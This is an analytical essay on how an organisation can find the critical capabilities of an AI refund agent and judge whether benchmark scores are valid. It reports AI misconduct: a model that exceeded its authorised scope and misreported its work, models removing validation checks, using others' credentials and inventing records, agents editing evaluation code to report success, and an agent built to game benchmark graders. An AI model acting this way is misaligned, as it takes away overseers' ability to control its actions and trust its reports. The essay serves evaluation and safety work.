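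OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle harder tasks with less human help, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that during testing the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done, and OpenAI described its behaviour as more deceptive than its predecessor's. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation or on how it reported its work to the user.

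Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model showed less "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Both articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report, and neither reports how often the model overstepped. They do show that a developer held back a model because of what it tended to do, even though it was in some ways more useful than its predecessor.

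OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after the decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same week, OpenAI wrote that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's report on its tests of the new model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment (how far a model behaves as intended) but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

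That weakness would matter more in the approval version of the refund role than in the direct one, because the employee relies on the agent's stated reason. An agent that leaves out an inconvenient fact undermines human approval as a safeguard. Adding approval therefore makes honest reporting more important, even though it relaxes the requirement for identifying bookings.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* contains examples closer to the split payment. AI auditors, given a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour, found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, using other people's credentials to complete tasks, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search shows that models will do these things under some conditions, but not how often they do them in ordinary work. OpenAI also describes an agent that disabled security alerts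 because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. That agent seems to have misread its instructions rather than knowingly broken them. The two faults look alike from outside, but clearer instructions would help only with the misreading.

It seems better to keep capabilities that do harm by being too strong separate from critical capabilities, although the definition could be stretched to include them, because the two call for different remedies. If an agent cannot identify bookings, the airline needs a better agent or more checks, whereas if an agent is too good at getting around obstacles, the airline needs one that stops when told to, or software that enforces the limit. Safety frameworks are compatible with this distinction. OpenAI's framework defines undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", and Google DeepMind may accept a model at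 its tracked level for misalignment if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for the harm.

A more capable model can also make a propensity a requirement. An agent that would never come up with splitting a payment does not need to be disposed against it. If the airline switches to a model that can work out this option, the agent's safety depends on whether the model is inclined to use it.

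### Objections to the definition

Some would object that failure modes are critical, not capabilities, and this is largely right. A weakness in reading bookings does no harm until it leads to a failure such as a wrong refund. The same weakness may also cause many harmless mistakes, and a wrong refund may have other causes, such as a fraudster's lie. A capability is critical only because of the failures it prevents, so a list of critical capabilities is of little use unless it names those failures.

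But an organisation cannot work from failure modes alone, because it will not think of them all. Prunty and colleagues argue that a deployed system will very likely face combinations of demands that nobody tested, and that knowing its capabilities lets people predict how it will cope. An airline that knows its agent confuses similar bookings can expect errors when a customer has booked the same flight for two travellers, even if no test included that case. With fraud, there may be no single capability to measure because the attacker chooses the method, so the airline would do better to test directly whether fraud succeeds.

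Any list of capabilities is also partly arbitrary. Prunty and colleagues began with 18. They dropped two from their measurements of AI systems because the two AI models that rated the test questions gave conflicting ratings of how much the questions required them. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight because many tended to be needed for the same questions. One of the dropped capabilities was attention and inhibitory control, which includes the ability to hold back an action. They had a good technical reason for dropping it, but a refund agent may need it badly.

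How finely the airline divides capabilities can even reverse the result of the test. In the direct version, the weaker agent's trouble with bookings adds $1,710 to the loss per 1,000 conversations. If the airline treated bookings on each of 20 routes as a separate capability, and the loss fell evenly across them, each would add only about $86. None would be critical, although the total harm would be the same. The airline can avoid this by treating tasks that are likely to get worse together as one capability. A change of model would probably affect all 20 routes, so they belong together. If the trouble came from a corrupted timetable for a single route, it would make sense to treat that route separately. The grouping still requires some judgement, which the airline can check by comparing the list with the total loss it is supposed to explain.

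The most practically important objection is that roles change after deployment. An administrator can raise a refund ceiling in a minute, and a capability that was not critical at $1,000 may be critical at $5,000. Prunty and colleagues expect the demands of work to change far more slowly than AI capabilities, which may be true of the mental abilities a job requires but not of limits like this one. The airline should therefore record what it held fixed when it applied the test, and repeat the test when any of it changes.

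Google DeepMind has a comparable rule for new model versions. It repeats its full assessment if a version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An airline would need a wider rule that also covers changes in tools, permissions, customers and staff.

Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding on them. The employee who approves refunds may catch 90 per cent of the wrong requests in the first month but only 50 per cent a year later, after seeing thousands of correct ones. Identifying bookings has then become critical in the approval version, although the agent and the written rules have not changed. The airline will find out in time only if it keeps measuring the catch rate, for instance by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue.

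## Methods for finding a role's critical capabilities

The airline can test whether a capability is critical only after someone has thought of it, so it needs a systematic way to list candidates. Job analysis starts from the work people do, hazard analysis starts from possible harms, and capability profiling starts from a general list of mental abilities. For a role as specific as the refund agent's, combining job analysis and hazard analysis gives the most useful list.

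### Job analysis

Psychologists developed job analysis to help organisations select and train people. One of the older methods, the critical incident technique, grew out of work for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. Flight schools had recorded why they dismissed trainee pilots, but many of the reasons were as vague as "poor judgment", which is hard to test for. In *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954), John Flanagan recommended collecting reports of specific events instead.

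The analyst first states the aim of the job, then decides who should report incidents and what counts as one. People who do or supervise the work describe occasions when someone's behaviour clearly helped or hindered the aim, including the circumstances, what the person did and the result. The analyst sorts these incidents into types of behaviour, which become the job's critical requirements. Flanagan suggested that a collection is large enough when another 100 incidents add only two or three new behaviours.

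Suppose an employee at the airline recalls a man who wanted the refund for a cancelled family trip on his own card. The employee refused because the payment record showed his former wife's name. The analyst learns from this incident that the job requires checking who is entitled to the money, which would not be clear from a job description that lists "excellent customer service".

But people can report only the incidents they noticed, which will rarely include overpayments that passengers kept quiet about. They also won't think to report the basic abilities that every colleague has. The airline can partly make up for this by adding incidents from a trial of the agent, since the agent's mistakes may be nothing like an employee's.

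A task inventory covers a job more evenly. O\*NET lists the tasks in each occupation and has workers report whether each task is part of their job, how often they do it and how important it is. A task counts as core if at least 67 per cent of workers do it and their average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. This is a sensible way to describe a typical job, but it can exclude rare tasks with severe consequences from the core. For example, if only half of ticket agents ever deal with a stolen card, recognising one is not a core task, however much money it saves.

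Many trainers, particularly in the armed forces, rate tasks by difficulty as well as importance and frequency. In a common decision tree, difficult and important tasks get normal training if they are frequent and extra practice if they are rare, because people forget what they seldom do. A language model does not lose skills through disuse, but rare tasks still deserve special attention because a trial will contain few of them. The difficulty ratings are less useful for an agent because they reflect what people find hard.

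The wording of a task can also affect how people judge it. In a 2022 OECD pilot, 12 computer scientists judged whether AI could carry out 13 tasks from vocational exams. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that their average confidence in AI's ability was 35 per cent for a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19 per cent for a chemical hair treatment, which was described thoroughly. Kalamova suggests that a short description can make a task look simpler than it is, though the manicure may also be easier. An inventory of a role's tasks that lists only "process refunds" would leave out nearly everything that makes refunds risky.

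### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong, including things that have never happened. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from US military procedures of the 1940s, engineers list a system's parts or steps and ask how each could fail, what the failure would cause and how anyone would detect it. They commonly rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number.

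Multiplying the ratings can be misleading. Suppose the airline rates payments to fraudsters 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, and rates wrong baggage fees 3, 8 and 6. Both failures score 144, although the airline would hardly consider them equally urgent. The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 9 need not be three times as bad as a severity of 3, and the product has no clear meaning. In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the product with a table that puts severity first. If the airline can estimate costs and probabilities, it can calculate the expected loss instead.

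A deeper weakness of FMEA is that it considers one failure at a time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can cause a loss even when every part works properly. Suppose the airline cancels a flight, and its payment system will automatically refund every passenger overnight. That evening, a passenger writes to the agent. The reservation shows a cancelled flight and no refund, and the fare rules entitle the passenger to one, so the agent pays it. A few hours later, the payment system pays it again, even though both it and the agent did what the airline designed them to do.

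System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to finding such cases because it treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts model a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which act on the processes below them and receive feedback from them (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). The method has four steps.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, along with the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the airline, one loss is paying money it does not owe, and one hazard is a booking that both the agent and the payment system can refund. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the airline must never refund more than the passenger paid.

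The second step is to draw the controllers and the connections between them. The agent controls the refund tool and receives the reservation and the tool's replies as feedback. In the approval version of the role, an employee sits between the agent and the payment.

Third, the analysts take each action a controller can perform and consider how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard types of unsafe action, which look like this for a refund:

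| Type of unsafe action | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Acting when it causes a hazard | The agent pays a passenger whose fare does not allow a refund |
| Failing to act when needed | The agent refuses a passenger whose flight the airline cancelled |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before checking whether another refund is due overnight |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The agent keeps resending a payment after the tool times out |

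The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The agent might pay a forbidden refund because it misread the fare rules, because a customer kept pressing it until it gave in, or because the fare table was out of date. A better model might fix the misreading, but it wouldn't correct the table. STPA's main advantage for the airline is that it helps separate failures that depend on the agent's capabilities from those that need a different remedy.

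Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to AI agents. Their example agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using tools for listing events, changing them and sending emails. In one scenario, the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues, although no tool has failed and nobody has attacked the system.

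To anticipate such cases, the researchers list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then invert those values to get losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Colleagues value timely communication, so another is a late update. The researchers then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. In the example, the agent must leave private reasons for a change out of emails unless the user authorises sharing them, and must promptly notify everyone else attending of every change. Starting from what people value would help an airline that might otherwise list only its own losses.

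Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent enforces. Some rules block a flow of data or require a follow-up action, others allow safe actions, and the rest make the user confirm doubtful ones. The researchers checked the idea in a formal model, where an automatic search of sequences of limited length found leaks without the rules but none with them. This result depends on private data being labeled correctly, and the researchers had not yet built the software for a working agent.

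Such rules can shorten a list of critical capabilities. If the refund tool and the payment system both reject any payment that would bring the total refunded above what the passenger paid, the airline no longer depends on the agent to notice another refund. The hazard analysis is therefore worth doing before testing any agents.

The main drawback is the work involved. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes methods like STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive, which is a reason to have a language model do the analysis. The paper applies STPA to tools that do this and finds hazards in them too. For example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

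Hazard analysis can also miss harms that nobody doing it thinks of, and a ready-made list helps a little. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that Singapore's national framework for AI agents, unveiled in January 2026, lists erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. An airline focused mainly on money would probably overlook unfair actions, such as an agent making exceptions more readily for customers who write fluent English.

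### Capability profiling

Capability profiling describes a job and an agent in terms of the same abilities, so that an organisation can compare the two. One detailed example is an August 2026 study by Prunty and colleagues, which began with 18 abilities from psychology and cognitive science, including planning, working memory, language and theory of mind (reasoning about other people's goals, beliefs and desires).

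To measure these abilities in AI systems, they assembled questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much of each ability every question demands. After dropping two abilities and merging many of the others, they had 19,535 rated questions and eight dimensions:

- episodic memory, for past events
- semantic memory, for facts
- object permanence, or keeping track of things that are out of sight
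- language
- social cognition
- instrumental reasoning, about how objects and actions bring about results
- information integration and control
- action planning and simulation

The researchers then gave the questions to six AI systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. They used an item-response model, which estimates ability from right and wrong answers while allowing for the difficulty of each question. For every dimension a question requires, the model calculates the margin between the system's level and the question's demand. It combines these margins using a rule that falls between taking their average and taking their minimum, so strengths partly make up for weaknesses but the weakest ability counts most. A larger combined margin makes a correct answer more likely. Fitting the model to the systems' answers gives an estimate of each ability, with a range of uncertainty.

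The researchers checked the procedure on 20 simulated agents with known abilities. The estimates correlated with the true levels at 0.84 on average. The simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so this result does not show that real AI systems combine their abilities as the analysis assumes. All six real systems had similar profiles. They were generally strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence.

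For the job side, the researchers surveyed employees in six domains, from warehouse work to client care, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each employee chose the five most important of 18 work activities, such as checking, problem solving or building rapport. For each activity, the employee imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them. The researchers then averaged the points for each ability, counting unpicked abilities as zero.

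Problem solving and decision making ranked as the most important activities overall. For almost every activity, workers gave the most points to planning, working memory, language, and memory for facts and procedures. The jobs differed mainly in their secondary abilities. For example, workers in hospitality, sales and client care gave more points than average to theory of mind and empathy. If nearly every job relies on the same core abilities, a list this general is unlikely to show which abilities matter especially for paying refunds.

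Listening came last among the 18 activities, even though the survey defined it to include taking instructions and reading documents. People may take listening for granted, or they may find five other activities more important. A refund agent that misread its instructions or the fare rules could still do a lot of harm.

The study combines the two sides in a suitability score:

S = (w₁θ₁^p + w₂θ₂^p + …)^(1/p)

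Here θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the agent's levels in each ability, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the employees' points, scaled to add up to 1. The exponent p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 the score is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, which raises each level to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With a very large negative p, only the weakest ability counts.

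In a hypothetical example, an activity depends on three abilities with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One agent has levels 8, 8 and 1 in these abilities, and another has level 5 in all three.

| Rule | Agent at 8, 8 and 1 | Agent at 5, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 7.3 | 5 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 6.5 | 5 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 4.7 | 5 |
| Weakest ability (p → −∞) | 1 | 5 |

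The uneven agent wins by a wide margin under the first two rules and loses under the others. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean by default, and present p as a choice for whoever deploys the system rather than something to estimate from data. (One system ranked first for all 18 activities at this setting.)

If the third ability is identifying the right booking, the geometric mean gives the higher score to an agent that could send large refunds to the wrong people. The problem gets worse when an ability is rarely needed, since few employees will pick it. If its weight is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the other weights are raised to keep the total the same, the uneven agent's geometric mean rises from 6.5 to 7.8. If its weight is zero, the ability is ignored, even under the rule that counts only the weakest ability.

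The airline also can't solve this by choosing a very negative p. If the third ability is polite phrasing, the weakest-ability rule rejects the better agent for a flaw that hardly matters. No single value of p is right in both cases, because the formula contains no information about harm. The airline would do better to set a minimum level for each critical capability, reject any agent that falls below one, and use an average only to compare the remaining agents.

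Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the employees' importance weights cannot provide such minimum levels. They would like to rate workplace tasks on the same 0 to 5 scale as the benchmark questions, which would let them predict the probability of success.

The survey also relies on introspection. Employees rarely chose metacognition (judging one's own thoughts and performance) or object permanence, and the researchers suspect that people find these abilities hard to notice in themselves. Employees could also choose only five abilities per activity, which makes such omissions more likely. In a smaller set of interviews, experienced employees instead rated all 18 abilities for their role and for three of its core duties. A customer service employee, for example, rated the abilities for duties such as informing customers about their rights. An airline could use the same approach for refunds.

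General lists of abilities can also confuse the people who use them. In a second OECD pilot, experts rated AI on the same vocational tasks using a different list, 18 capabilities from the consultancy McKinsey. The experts found the categories unclear and inconsistently structured, and the scales ambiguous, especially about what counted as human level. Prunty and colleagues took more care to prevent confusion. They gave employees definitions and examples, and removed 66 responses from people who scored under 50 per cent on a quiz about the abilities.

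Even a perfect survey would only describe how people do the work, and an AI system may do it differently. The researchers give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and procedural memory but AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. The only solution the researchers see is to compare the predictions with what happens after deployment.

Finally, the study profiles models without scaffolds. A scaffold that tracks background changes can make up for a model's poor object permanence, and well-described tools make it easier to see which actions are available. The benchmarks were also mostly text-based, with little interactive tool use. An agent's abilities could therefore be better or worse than its model's profile suggests. Because of these limits, profiling cannot identify the critical capabilities of a particular role, but it is useful for narrowing down which jobs to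 try an agent in, as the researchers recommend.

### From capability to risk

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework starts with what an agent can do, then considers the harm that could result. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines a capability as an action the system can carry out by itself with its tools and resources. By this definition, an agent that can issue refunds has the capability for business transactions, even if it gets every refund wrong.

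An organisation first lists the system's components, design and capabilities. For each, it considers whether the agent could fail, an outsider could manipulate it, or a tool or resource could malfunction. It then matches these failures with nine categories of hazard, from data breaches to misrepresentation, and records the plausible combinations in a risk register. The organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, applies controls to those that reach its thresholds, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

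The paper uses a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web and writes reports as an example. The framework's draft register lists 38 risks for this assistant. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 risks remain, and these require 17 controls. One of the 10 is hidden instructions on malicious websites, which the paper rates at 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood.

For the refund agent, an hour or two spent using the register as a checklist would be worthwhile, because it would turn up unauthorised transactions, leaked payment credentials and inaccurate promises in official communications. Khoo and colleagues also mention tools that fail to verify a user's identity before a privileged action. One control they suggest is to let an agent propose transactions while a separate controller executes them, which resembles the approval version of the role.

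Requiring a risk to reach both thresholds is a weakness. The research assistant's settings would discard a risk with the highest possible impact if its likelihood were 3. For an airline, that could mean ignoring an occasional but very expensive fraud. The airline could fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

The paper also suggests keeping only the risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps the risk register short and credible, but it would probably exclude the double refund, because that arises from one airline's particular combination of systems. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes a similar method of listing an agent's capabilities and mapping them to an existing catalogue of AI risks. Both methods are better suited to checking a list of hazards than to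 finding the skills that would prevent them.

### A list for the refund agent

To draw up its own list, the airline collects incidents from its refund staff and works through the ways a refund could be unsafe. It notes which capability would have prevented each failure and groups the capabilities likely to get worse together. It then supposes each group drops to the level of a plausible weaker agent. As before, the airline tolerates an expected loss of $1,000 per 1,000 conversations, 100 of which lead to a refund. The present loss is $290 in the direct version and $209 in the approval version. The airline also decides that no single event may cost more than $50,000. All these figures are invented.

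| Capability | Weaker agent's mistakes | Loss in the direct version | Loss in the approval version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying identity | 2 refunds of $900 to the wrong person or on the wrong booking | $2,000 | $380 |
| Computing amounts | 10 overpayments of $150 | $1,790 | $959 |
| Holding to policy under pressure | 3 forbidden refunds of $400 | $1,490 | $329, or $1,409 if the agent's promises bind the airline |
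| Stopping and escalating | 3 repeat payments for every refund during a four-hour fault | About $100,000 in one event | Little, if the employee notices the repeats |

(The first three rows show expected losses per 1,000 conversations.)

**Verifying identity** requires the agent to find the booking the customer means and check who paid for it. The software already establishes who has logged in, but the incident with the former wife's card shows why that is not enough. As before, the employee in the approval version catches 90 per cent of the agent's mistakes in this task.

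**Computing amounts** is an obvious candidate from job analysis, because staff must handle partly used tickets, vouchers and non-refundable fees. The approval version helps less here, because an employee who sees the sum but does not recalculate it might catch only half of the overpayments, leaving a loss of $959. At that loss the capability falls just short of being critical, but it would become critical if the employee caught fewer than about 47 per cent of the overpayments.

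**Holding to policy under pressure** means applying the fare rules even when a customer pleads, threatens or claims that another employee has already agreed. It requires the capability to work out what the rules allow and a propensity not to give in. Approval does not protect the airline if the agent has already made a binding promise in the chat, so a hazard analysis should treat the agent's messages to customers as actions, like its calls to the refund tool.

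**Stopping and escalating** matters most when something unusual happens. Suppose that for four hours the refund tool makes payments correctly but reports that they failed. An airline with 200,000 conversations a month would handle about 111 refunds in that time. If the agent tried each one three more times, at $300 a payment, the airline would lose about $100,000. Spread over a year, this adds only about $42 per 1,000 conversations, so the capability is critical because of the limit on losses from single events. To avoid the loss, the agent must recognise that an error message does not prove a payment failed, then stop and pass the case to an employee.

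The approval version also needs honest reporting, and both versions need the date and time, which the scaffold can supply.

Each item includes the failure it should prevent, which will make tests easier to write. To check whether the list is complete, the airline can use Flanagan's stopping rule and sort the next 100 incidents from a trial by the capability each one required. If more than two or three required a capability that is not on the list, the airline should keep looking for missing capabilities.

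## Whether a benchmark score measures the ability it names

The airline's manager now has a list of critical capabilities and a leaderboard on which some agents outscore others. The tempting inference is "A outscored B on this benchmark, so choose A for this role". It needs four premises:

1. The score reflects the ability it names, so A really is better than B at customer service.
2. That ability carries over to the role.
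3. Average success stands for dependable performance.
4. All failures cost the same.

The fourth premise is false in most roles, including the refund role, where one wrong refund cost as much as 180 small errors. The other three are less obviously false. If the first is false, the second and third hardly matter, because A may have outscored B for reasons unrelated to customer service.

### Validity and its kinds

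The American psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of test scores, although people often call the test itself valid or invalid. A written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park.

Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, turned this idea into a procedure. The user of a test writes out the steps that lead from the score to the decision, then checks the evidence for each, especially the doubtful ones. The four premises form an argument of this kind. In Kane's approach, an ambitious use of a score needs more evidence than a modest one. If a manager uses the leaderboard to choose four agents for a trial, the only risk is leaving out a good one, but using it instead of a trial relies on all four premises.

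Content validity, one of the three kinds of validity that psychologists traditionally distinguish, is the degree to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. A test of calculating refunds has poor content validity if every customer in it has a completely unused ticket, because real customers also have vouchers and partly used tickets.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If a benchmark's grader accepts "120" but not "$120.00", an agent could calculate every refund correctly and still fail, so the score would partly measure formatting.

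Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with a separate measure of what the user cares about. For a coding agent, that measure could be whether the people who maintain a project would accept the agent's repairs. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers to review repairs that the grader of SWE-bench Verified had passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half. They work on only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the exact share is uncertain, but they clearly expect a repair to do more than pass the tests.

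Messick treated construct validity as the general concept, with content and criterion evidence supporting it. Researchers who study AI benchmarks often use the term in this broad sense.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the designers of language model benchmarks support their claims. They started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the less relevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

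| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Includes tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain | At least 27% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81% |
| Compares results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53% |

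The percentages are approximate, because a second reviewer who independently checked 46 of the papers agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Even when a paper defines the ability, people may disagree about the definition. Bean and colleagues judged 48 per cent of the definitions to be contested. For example, people understand "harmlessness" in many ways. Two benchmarks with the same word in their titles may therefore measure different things.

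Easily obtained tasks can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

The lack of statistics matters most to someone reading a leaderboard. An agent that passes 42 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's original airline set scores 84 per cent. If we treat those tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so another agent that passed 40 tasks could easily be just as good.

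Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limitations of any reused data, prepare for models having seen the tasks before, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it names. Measuring only the ability can mean testing the required answer format separately, so that a formatting failure does not count as a failure of reasoning. Analysing the errors helps check the whole design. For example, if most of the agents that fail a refund test do so because they misread the date format, the test is largely measuring something other than the ability to handle refunds.

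The review covers what designers reported, so a benchmark without published evidence of validity might still measure the ability it names well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, although buyers may see these just as often.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent's tasks are harder to set up and grade than a list of questions, because the agent acts in an environment and may leave behind changed files or database records instead of a short answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements that a benchmark for agents must meet for its score to reflect the ability it names. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has that ability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent solved the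 task.

The original τ-bench violates task validity. In tasks where the policy forbids what the customer wants, an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the airline tasks are of this kind, so an agent that returned empty responses scored 38 per cent on the airline set. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had scored 35 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the retail tasks have this flaw.

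An agent that scores 85 per cent must be doing much more than staying silent, but the flaw also makes it hard to distinguish a competent agent from an unhelpful one. Suppose one agent correctly handles 60 per cent of both the forbidden and the permitted requests. Another refuses nearly everyone, so it correctly handles all the forbidden requests but only 35 per cent of the permitted ones. Both score about 60 per cent, although the second turns away roughly two-thirds of the customers entitled to what they want. The manager should find out whether the current version of the benchmark still has this flaw.

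Outcome validity can fail when benchmarks grade security repairs. Many benchmarks pass a repair if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 real security bugs. As well as checking whether each repair stopped the crash, they ran the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the actual fix. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61 per cent. One kind of bad repair makes the program return an error whenever its input looks unusual, which stops the crash but also blocks legitimate uses.

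Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke when the websites they used changed. According to Zhu and colleagues, this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

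An agent can also attack the grading software. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored at or near 100 per cent on several well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. The team set out to exploit the benchmarks, so its result does not show that any leaderboard score is dishonest. But Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents that were not built to cheat changed the evaluation code to report success regardless of what they had done.

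### Two audits of coding benchmarks

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a stricter audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

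The most common flaw was a test that requires the solution to be written in one way. In one problem, the agent has to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not mentioned in the problem report, so a working repair fails if its function has another name. Other tests check for things that were not in the report. One report describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three.

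The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that a strong model often fails, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500, which is more than the 5 to 10 per cent that the research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

These flaws matter more as scores rise. When the best agents solved 40 per cent of the problems, most of their failures must have been on sound problems. By the time of the audit, the best score was 80.9 per cent. That leaves about 96 failures, most of which could be on the 82 flawed problems. At that level, a two-point lead may only mean that one model is better at guessing function names.

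The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most of the problems where wrong repairs pass the tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect because tests that missed important cases had let wrong repairs pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark published by the data company Scale that has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 to be broken (27 per cent of the benchmark), while engineers in a separate review put the number at 249 (34 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30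 per cent of the tasks are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. The two estimates are roughly compatible, because OpenAI's also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

The best models pass 80.3 per cent of the public tasks. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete repairs that weak tests failed to catch, and others may depend on guessing or remembering a requirement missing from the prompt.

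OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, but that is a weak reason to dismiss its findings. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a benchmark whose answers have leaked can make a company's rivals look better. However, OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, reported the same problem in its own models, and later criticised the replacement it had recommended.

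### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. The model may then pass by recalling an answer it could not have worked out. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its problems and solutions come from public software projects that many model developers use as training data.

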